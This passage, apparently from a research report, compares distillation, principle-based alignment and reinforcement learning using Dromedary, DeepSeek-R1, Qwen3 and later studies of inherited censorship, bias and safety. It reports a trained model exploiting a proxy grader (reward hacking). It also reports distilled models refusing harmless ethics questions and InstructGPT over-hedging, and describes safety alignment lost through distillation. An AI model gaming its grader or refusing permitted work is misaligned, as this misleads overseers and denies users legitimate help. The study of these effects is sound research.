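Sun and colleagues also trained a version of Alpaca on the same 65-billion-parameter base, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. The first two columns of scores come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column shows how often each model picks the less harmful of two answers.

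| Model | Source of the training signal | Truthful (%) | Truthful and informative (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | None | 57 | 53 | 71 |
| Alpaca 65B | text-davinci-003 | 47 | 47 | 76 |
| Dromedary 65B | Own answers, 16 principles | 72 | 61 | 91 |
| text-davinci-003 | Human labels | 60 | 59 | not given |
| Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT | 84 | 84 | not given |

Dromedary did better than Alpaca in every column, and on TruthfulQA it also beat Alpaca's teacher. Alpaca was less truthful than its own base model, which fits the earlier argument that imitating a teacher with more knowledge trains a student to guess. But Vicuna, a fifth of Dromedary's size, did far better than either by learning from ChatGPT. On these scores, aligning a model with principles worked better than distilling a mediocre teacher but worse than distilling a good one.

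GPT-4's ratings on Vicuna's 80 questions also put Dromedary ahead of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but behind ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary was weakest on knowledge, role-play and writing. The researchers ran no human evaluation, so this ranking depends on GPT-4, whose ratings were easily swayed by style in earlier tests.

The method has other weaknesses. The last stage made answers longer and more informative, but it lowered accuracy on the full set of choices about helpfulness, honesty and harm from 85% to 83%. Dromedary sometimes made up facts, against its own principles. In one published example, a user asked whether Asians can be trusted. Dromedary listed survey figures on Americans' views of Asians, whereas text-davinci-003 replied that people should judge individuals. Reducing the number of human labels also required extra compute, since a large model had to generate more than 600,000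 answers.

### Bias without a teacher

Training without a teacher model avoids inheriting its biases, but the model can still pick up those of the people who supply the training signal. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a demographic survey, three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the reward model often learned from a choice that another contractor would have disagreed with.

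Some human feedback comes from people the developer did not select. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using users' votes as the preference labels.

The instructions to raters also introduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. It wrote, for example, that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Anthropic's first instruction on harm had a similar effect because raters who followed it rewarded evasive answers. A student model can copy similar habits from its teacher, but here the developer knows which instruction caused the habit and can change that instruction.

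The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human data, as a rule of thumb, as "high-noise and low-bias" compared with AI feedback. The contractors' disagreements are an example of the noise. The hedging and the evasion are exceptions to the low bias, because raters who share an instruction tend to err in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't cancel the error. AI judges have the same problem, and a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that their bias or overconfidence can distort the objective.

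Written principles reflect the choices of whoever writes them. Bai and colleagues picked theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should rewrite them. Sun and colleagues brainstormed their 16, partly from Anthropic's principles and those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, so other developers' decisions reached Dromedary through its rules, though their models' outputs did not. One of the worked examples has the assistant begin "As an AI language model", a phrase familiar from ChatGPT, and many of Dromedary's published answers begin the same way. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one, which at least makes them easier to inspect than a million comparisons that nobody could read and summarize.

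The base model is another source of bias. On two tests of social stereotypes, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, despite the contractors' work. A model that judges answers by a principle also relies on what it learned in pretraining about words such as "ethical". A distilled student has these problems too, since it starts from a base model and learns from a teacher that people have trained. From-scratch alignment removes one source of inherited bias, the outside teacher, and the developer can examine most of the others.

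### Experts as teachers

One defence of distillation is that Western developers do it too, with people as the teachers. Through companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, they pay specialists in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write out their reasoning. On this view, Chinese developers learn from Western models mainly because it is cheaper and quicker than managing experts, and they could hire their own experts if they lost access to those models.

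The comparison is accurate for demonstrations but less so for rankings, since a model trained on rankings can improve on its raters' own work. Experts may also know things no existing model does, and they have agreed to sell their answers for training, which providers of closed models generally have not.

Experts are scarce, however, and judging a long piece of work takes time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how few expert judgements a developer needs for tasks that no program can check. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for experiments in alignment research. Training directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The researchers treated those gains as the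 most that training could achieve.

To reduce the number of judgements needed from the expert, the researchers used a proxy reward model, a copy of the model in training that graded the model's work in the expert's place. The expert occasionally wrote detailed feedback on new samples, and the researchers used it to correct the proxy, either by putting a grading rubric in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on the feedback.

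| Proxy reward model | Share of the maximum gain, stories | Share of the maximum gain, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on written feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The proxies failed in a consistent way. At first, training raised the scores from both the proxy and the expert. Within a few hundred steps, the model was producing work that the proxy overrated, and the expert's scores fell while the proxy's stayed high. The researchers found this hard to reverse, so they had to stop and check often. With rubrics, the expert spent most of their time checking and choosing between proxies. New rubrics added little after the first correction. In one run that put graded examples in the prompt, the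 stories became extremely long and began to switch languages.

Fine-tuned proxies lasted longer, but only if they learned from the expert's written reasons. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of every correction, even though it had as many judgements as the best version. Written feedback alone worked about as well as written feedback with scores. This counts against the usual RLHF practice of keeping the rater's choice and discarding the reason for it. Choosing which samples to show the expert made no difference, although it helped a lot in *RLTHF*, where people corrected labels on a fixed set of answers.

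The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger Claude model standing in for a person, so Ye and Benton's version of the method was distillation with the teacher as judge. Human experts may be less consistent. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The method would also still need a lot of time from human experts. A tenth of 100,000 judgements is 10,000, which would take 5,000 hours at half an hour each.

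## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3: the same small model trained both ways

In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs neither expert judges nor a teacher, so its main cost is computing. In 2025 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, each trained one copy of a small model by this method and another by distillation. The distilled copy did better in both cases, but each developer had already used reinforcement learning to make the large teacher.

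### How DeepSeek made its teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any demonstrations. At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer and attempts that separated the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The training method, GRPO, then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

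advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

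Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either.

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored only 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. To produce R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's reasoning traces, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural style. This raised the IFEval score to 71.7% but lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. More reinforcement learning, a larger round of fine-tuning and a last round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety raised IFEval to 83.3% and AIME to 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% against 75.8%. OpenAI had seen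 a similar loss in performance, an "alignment tax", with InstructGPT.

DeepSeek's report describes a teacher aligned from scratch, but the teacher's base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages and e-books, and noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Qwen-32B and R1's samples

DeepSeek then trained Qwen-32B, one of Alibaba's base models, in two ways. One copy went through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other had only supervised fine-tuning, on the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek collected for R1's larger round of fine-tuning. About 78% were reasoning problems with traces from an intermediate version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only the traces that reached a correct answer. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

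The fine-tuned copy did better, and its AIME 2024 score of 72.6% was close to R1's. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the more economical way to train a small model, but that going further may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The comparison supports only the first claim, though the second is a reasonable inference because no model stronger than R1 had supplied the traces.

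The student's other scores were further from R1's. The table compares the student with Dev3, an intermediate DeepSeek model trained on the same samples but built on the company's much larger base model. In Arena-Hard, a model judges answers to difficult user requests. The student's scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Test (%) | Qwen-32B after R1's samples | Dev3 | R1 after its last round |
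|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 72.5 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 60.8 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek collected the student's training samples before R1's last round of reinforcement learning, so they didn't include the behaviour R1 learned in that round. The round hardly changed R1's mathematics and science scores but added 17 points on Arena-Hard. The student therefore acquired most of R1's mathematical ability but much less of its final alignment.

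### Qwen3-8B

The Qwen team ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from its teachers' text, then trained one copy with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code and another with on-policy distillation on the same kinds of problem. The team reported average scores and pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

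| Training | AIME 2024 average (%) | AIME 2024 pass@64 (%) | AIME 2025 average (%) | AIME 2025 pass@64 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | 42.0 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores with a tenth of the compute. The student still scored lower than Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the two teachers the team used for its small models. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% and 72.9% on the two AIME exams.

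The Qwen team takes the pass@64 scores as evidence that distillation expanded what the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the difference is only one problem in 2024 and one in 2025. The gains in average score are much stronger evidence.

Both copies had also learned from a teacher before the comparison began. The 17,920 GPU-hours therefore cover adding reinforcement learning to a distilled student, and aligning the same model from scratch would probably have taken more.

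Alignment transferred more fully from the Qwen3 teachers than from R1. Qwen3-14B, another student from the same programme, scored 91.7% on Arena-Hard and 85.4% on IFEval, against 93.8% and 85.0% for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen teachers had finished all their training, including a stage of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task, before the students learned from them. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team used the same two phases, training on the teacher's text and then on-policy distillation, for the small models in its next family, which also handles images.

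### The teacher's bill

Neither student's cost includes the cost of the teacher. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 processors, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. An outside estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), based on the size of the model and its training data, gives about 2.5 million hours, so the reported hours are plausible. It assumes cheaper computing and puts the cost at only $2.9 million.

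DeepSeek's sum covers pretraining, extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. It excludes salaries, data, the experiments that preceded the final run and the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives a reinforcement learning cost for another reasoning model, the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-M1. That training used 512 H800s for three weeks, which is 258,048 GPU-hours, or about half a million dollars.

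By comparison, fine-tuning a student costs very little. R1's samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and that model uses 37 billion parameters per token, slightly more than Qwen-32B. At that rate, one pass over the samples would take about 780 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,550.

The next table combines the Qwen team's hours for each student with the cost of a hypothetical teacher, assumed to equal the cost of DeepSeek-V3 plus MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning. All hours are priced at $2 each. The table leaves out the student's pretraining, which both methods need.

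| What the developer pays for | One student | Ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on each student | $36,000 | $358,000 |
| Distillation from a teacher it already has | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| Distillation and the teacher's reinforcement learning | $520,000 | $552,000 |
| Distillation and the teacher's whole training | $6.1 million | $6.1 million |

Distillation saves about 16,000 GPU-hours per student. A developer that already has a large base model and runs reinforcement learning on it only to make a teacher would need to distill about 16 students to save as many GPU-hours as that training used. If it also had to pretrain the teacher, it would need about 190. These numbers are rough, because the hours come from different hardware and Qwen's own teachers may have needed much less reinforcement learning than MiniMax-M1. They also don't account for the distilled student's higher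 score.

Few developers would train a teacher only to distill it. Qwen distilled six small models from teachers that it also released as products, so it could reasonably treat the teachers' cost as already spent. An outside developer that uses an openly released teacher can also exclude that cost, because another company paid it.

### Why distillation needed less computing

Generating text takes most of the time in both methods. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds when one teacher graded the student's answers. With three models involved in the grading, it took 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, because most of each step was spent generating the answers. On-policy distillation also requires the student to generate answers, so Qwen's tenfold saving probably came from needing fewer attempts.

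Distillation needs less computing because the teacher grades every token, even in an answer that fails. Under GRPO, a model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computing spent on that question is wasted.

Small models are at a particular disadvantage in reinforcement learning because they rarely solve hard problems. R1-Zero started with a very large base model that could already solve some AIME problems, and over millions of attempts it learned to solve them more consistently. Qwen-32B could learn from the results without repeating those attempts. Very few examples may be enough for such distillation. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that distillation on fewer than 920 examples improved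 a base model more than reinforcement learning did.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, proposed a deeper reason for the difference. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce, while distillation can bring in solutions that the base model lacked. Their measure is pass@k, which extends pass@64 to any number of attempts k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

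1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5%, but with 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average score rises to 45%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

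Yue and his co-authors found this pattern in models of several sizes, in mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. They also read the reasoning behind rare successes to see whether the base model had guessed. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that it solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution.

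This fits the earlier point that a reward can't create an answer the starting model would never give. DeepSeek explains its own success in a similar way, saying that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code and could generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

One objection is that pass@k at large k is a weak measure of usefulness, because a user with 128 answers still has to find the right one. Yue and colleagues accept this, and say they use the measure only to find the limits of a model's ability. Another objection is that the models may have had too little training. One of the coding models they tested was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or tasks with many rounds of feedback might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize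 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can already take a model beyond its base when the training follows a curriculum. The Qwen result falls between these positions, since reinforcement learning neither raised nor lowered pass@64.

Whether distillation adds new solutions also depends on the kind of distillation. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the on-policy method changes a token's score by an amount proportional to the probability the student already gives that token. If there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives 90% to one that the student gives only 0.1%, the paper's formula puts the upward push on that token's score at about 0.009. In supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, the average push is the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.9, which is about a hundred times as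 much. Training on a teacher's text can therefore introduce a step the student would almost never take, while on-policy distillation mainly strengthens steps the student already takes sometimes. This may partly explain why Qwen's two phases work well in that order.

### When the teacher does not fit the student

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, partly because the student's size limits the result. Among Qwen's distilled models, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.3% on AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter one 48.3% and the 0.6-billion-parameter one 10.7%. Their Arena-Hard scores fell just as steeply, from 91.7% to 43.1% and 8.5%, so the very small students did worse on both ability and alignment. But a larger student doesn't always score higher. DeepSeek's student based on Llama 70B scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, slightly less than the one based on Qwen-32B, which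 is less than half as big.

These scores can't show whether a wide gap between teacher and student is itself harmful, since small models do worse under any training. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) kept the student the same and changed the teacher. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer questions, then measured how often a larger Qwen3 model would penalise a correct answer from the student more heavily than a wrong one to the same question. A teacher whose penalties were unrelated to correctness would do so about half the time.

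| Questions | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36.3% | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Common sense | 36.7% | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| SuperGPQA (advanced subjects) | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.6% |

Quadrupling the teacher's size helped only a little in mathematics and common sense, and it made the guidance worse on SuperGPQA. Penalties add up over an answer, so longer answers tend to receive larger total penalties, and some of the grading errors may be due to length. Even so, a teacher can be more accurate on a subject than its student and still grade the student's reasoning badly, because the teacher would never have produced that reasoning.

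Zhan and colleagues also trained teachers to be easier or harder to learn from, by rewarding them for writing more or less like a student model. Students of the harder teachers collapsed, although those teachers scored as well as before. A provider might use this to protect a model from being copied.

Armandpour and colleagues estimated which next tokens would lead a small student to the right result at each point in an answer, then measured how closely the teacher's guidance agreed with those estimates. Agreement was higher when the student's answer was going to be wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B on a reading test, it averaged 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. These small values suggest that most of a teacher's corrections concern wording rather than reasoning.

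The best form of help also depended on the student. Showing the 1.7-billion-parameter model a summary of a correct solution instead of the full solution nearly doubled the agreement, but it slightly hurt the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which seemed to need every step. A solution written by a 32-billion-parameter model helped the smallest student on simple questions but not on hard mathematics. The researchers suspect that a student benefits only from reasoning it can follow, but this is still a hypothesis because they measured the direction of training and didn't train the students to see whether scores changed.

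### Why a model has to make its own attempts

For reinforcement learning, a developer can buy problems, write programs to check answers, and pay a stronger model to grade them, but the attempts have to come from the model being trained. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote, which is useful because the model tends to make those choices. Another model's attempts may contain mistakes this model would never make or solutions it can't yet reach.

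In principle, a developer could correct for this by weighting each borrowed attempt by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it soon becomes unusable. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% on each token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 10^41.

Zhan and colleagues had this problem when they estimated the divergence between a small Gemma model and its teacher. Their estimates for seven sets of questions ranged from 96 to 396 when they used text written by the student. When they used the teacher's text, corrected in this way, the estimates ranged from slightly below zero to about 100 billion.

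Bought traces work for supervised fine-tuning because imitation doesn't need the ratio. They can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning by raising its success rate, but they don't show which of the model's own habits lead to wrong answers. Even the choice of problems depends on that information. For Qwen3-VL, the team had an early version of its largest model try each question 16 times and discarded the questions it never got right.

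Attempts also go out of date as the model changes. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the model after each one. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the attempts. This difference was small enough to do no obvious harm, but DeepSeek still had to generate a new set after every 16 updates.

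## Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: which refusals and biases pass on

DeepSeek's distilled models inherited most of R1's mathematical ability, less of its general behavior, and almost none of its political censorship. Inherited censorship is nonetheless one of the US government's main concerns about Chinese models.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) measured R1's censorship with questions on topics that are sensitive in China. They wanted questions that R1 avoids but other models answer. Almost every assistant refuses to help build a bomb, so that kind of refusal isn't specific to DeepSeek. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was of little use because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, and many were requests that would be harmful in any country.

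The researchers collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped any prompt that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe, then any that R1 answered normally. This left only the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. A separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 topics gives a better idea of how often R1 censors. It censored every question on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward.

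R1 skipped its usual reasoning in every censored case. In 97% of them it gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. For example, when a user asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The censorship was nearly as complete when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese, but the rate fell to 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same topics without any sign of censorship, so it seems to have learned a reaction to direct questions while keeping the underlying knowledge.

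### Why the students answer

Naseh and colleagues ran the 10,030 prompts on the six students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Each student censored between 15 and 30 prompts, from 0.15% for the one built on Llama 70B to 0.30% for the one built on Qwen-32B. Most of these prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the student usually wrote a little reasoning before it refused. In one published example, it first introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1.

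The likely explanation is that most of the 800,000 training samples were problems in subjects such as mathematics and code. The student in the lethal-dose example copied its teacher's refusals only because that question was in its training set. If a question is missing, the loss has no term for it, and the student answers from what it learned elsewhere. Naseh and colleagues suspect that the data included a few censored samples, which would account for the handful of refusals, but they didn't confirm this.

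They did test the effect of censored samples, by adding a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 reasoning traces that Muennighoff and colleagues had collected for s1. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture, then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

| Censored samples added to the 1,000 traces | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
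| 10, one from each of ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, all with the same one-line refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten samples are about 1% of the mixture. LIMA used only 13 examples to introduce refusals of harmful requests, but they were unreliable. A stock answer is easier to copy than a judgement about harm, and the student copied it most faithfully when its wording was always the same.

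A developer who looked only at benchmarks would probably have missed the change. With 30 censored samples in the mixture, the student scored 81% on MATH-500, compared with 85% without them, and its scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond rose slightly. But the censorship spread to other Chinese topics, and the student answered some science questions without any reasoning, presumably because the censored samples had none.

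The near-zero rates for DeepSeek's own students have two limits. The count covers only refusals and stock statements, so it could miss a student that reasons at length and then gives a slanted answer. The students also answered only in English, and the language of a question can affect the answer even in models from non-Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. A student could pick up such a slant from its base model, regardless of its teacher.

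### Retraining R1 itself

The distilled students are much smaller than R1. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted the full-sized R1 without the censorship, so it retrained the model and released the result as R1 1776.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on topics that China censors. Experts listed about 300 such topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. The classifier identified 40,000 prompts, which came from users, according to The Decoder. Perplexity removed those containing personal information, produced a factual answer with R1-style reasoning for each remaining prompt, and fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers.

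On about 1,000 test prompts, the original R1 censored its answers to around 85%, and the retrained model censored none. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, reports that the retraining did not harm the model's reasoning. The published scores support this, since the largest change was a drop from 81.0% to 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one problem.

Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove censorship, about 130 per topic, whereas ten samples taught the Qwen student to censor one topic. This doesn't prove that censorship is harder to remove than to instill, because the models differ greatly in size and Perplexity may have used more data than it needed.

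Naseh and colleagues confirmed that R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 prompts, but doubted its accuracy. For 600 of the prompts, they compared its answers with answers they had obtained from the original R1 despite its censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. For example, R1 1776 said that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader in the 1989 protests and co-wrote Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy, and GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

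The margin may not mean much, because the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with the results of their own method and used judge models that had to pick one answer. But the errors resemble the guessing that Gudibande and colleagues warned of in 2023. Perplexity trained R1 to speak freely about 300 topics, and R1 may have lacked the information to answer accurately on some of them.

### A student that learned only finance

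Models distilled from R1 were trained on little or none of its censored text, but on a great deal of its other text. In 2026 the company CTGT tested whether a teacher's censorship can pass through training data on an unrelated subject. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), described the experiment on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later DeepSeek model, and the students were versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models. CTGT trained the students on finance problems, then asked teacher and students 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about a Chinese subject and one about a close equivalent elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Models from four American developers scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely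 with people's on a sample of 96. The difference between the two scores in a pair cancels out any general reluctance to discuss grim subjects.

DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points on the main political pairs. Every student's difference was within 1 point of its base model's. In Semafor's example, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that China had detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said the evidence showed that it did.

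Several readers on the forum called the result obvious because the finance data contained nothing about China. The training set was also very small. CTGT used 220 training prompts and kept 181 answers for fine-tuning, according to a passage from its write-up that one critic quoted, whereas R1's students learned from 800,000 samples. Gorlla replied that most companies distil for a narrow task like this one. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of ordinary business use, but such narrow training provides only weak evidence about a student trained on a teacher's answers across a wide range of topics.

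The experiment also covered only one teacher family and one student family, with no shared base model. CTGT expects transfer to be more likely within a family, and plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that a change in a teacher's readiness to refuse could pass to its students through harmless data alone.

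### Stereotypes and toxicity

Stock answers about Taiwan are easy to find and delete from a training set. Social bias is harder to filter out, because any answer that mentions people might contain some. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for social bias in reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model that had no special training in reasoning, and gave both the same tests.

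To test for stereotyping, the researchers used about 3,460 prompts and took five replies to each. A judge model marked the replies that endorsed a stereotype. To test for toxicity, they used 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and rated the replies with Perspective API, an automatic scorer. They repeated the tests with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In the "benign" condition, these instructions were neutral, even when the user prompts were provocative.

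They sorted the reasoning models into three groups by training method and averaged the results within each. All the figures are percentages.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 | 4.46 | 14.40 |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions that encourage bias without naming a group | 1.82 | 8.75 | 6.85 | 11.15 |
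| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 | 41.93 | 31.37 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 82.73 | 15.77 |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 | 82.72 | not given |

The distilled models stereotyped about twice as often as their instruction-tuned counterparts. Their toxicity was only slightly higher, and they were better at keeping personal data private. On the ethics test, a model reads a short scenario and decides whether someone acted wrongly. The distilled models refused to answer almost a third of these harmless questions and were less accurate on the ones they answered.

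Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. Their comparison can't establish this, because a distilled model has also had a lot more training on mathematics and code than its counterpart. That training might weaken earlier alignment regardless of where the examples came from.

The reinforcement learning group is an imperfect control for bias inherited from R1. A program that checks answers has no social attitudes to pass on, yet these models stereotyped even more than the distilled ones, which would suggest that further training is the cause. But one of them, DeepScaleR, started as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student, so it could have inherited a bias from R1 before its reinforcement learning began. The fine-tuned group has a similar problem because it includes s1.1, a later version of s1, and s1 itself learned from a stronger model's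 traces, which is also text-only distillation by the definitions used here.

The study also compares models with different starting points. DeepSeek built its smallest student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics, but the study compares it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained as a general assistant. Some of the difference may therefore come from alignment the student never received, rather than alignment it lost or a bias it inherited from R1.

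To separate these causes, a researcher would have to measure how often the teacher stereotypes, then train copies of one student on the same problems, using traces from teachers that stereotype more or less often. If the students' rates followed their teachers', the bias would be inherited. If every student's rate rose by the same amount, the further training would be responsible.

Kini and colleagues propose a warning sign that applies whatever the cause. They measured the KL divergence between each 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its counterpart, and found that a larger divergence often accompanied worse behaviour. The toxicity results fit this pattern less well. The distilled model had diverged slightly further than DeepScaleR on these prompts (357 to 346), yet the distilled group was much less toxic on average than the reinforcement learning group. Divergence measures how much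 a model has changed, not whether it has become worse. It also increases with reply length, and reasoning models write long replies.

### Students less safe than before

Kini and colleagues also compared the models' safety on a set of harmful requests. The instruction-tuned models scored 80% and the distilled models 20%. Again, some of the students may not have learned to refuse before distillation. Two other experiments avoid this problem by testing the same student before and after distillation.

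Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, used the medical model Meditron-7B as the teacher. They sent it 48,000 harmless medical questions and fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. The student matched its teacher well on ordinary medical questions. On prompts that asked for dangerous or unethical help, it gave unsafe content 86% of the time, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before fine-tuning.

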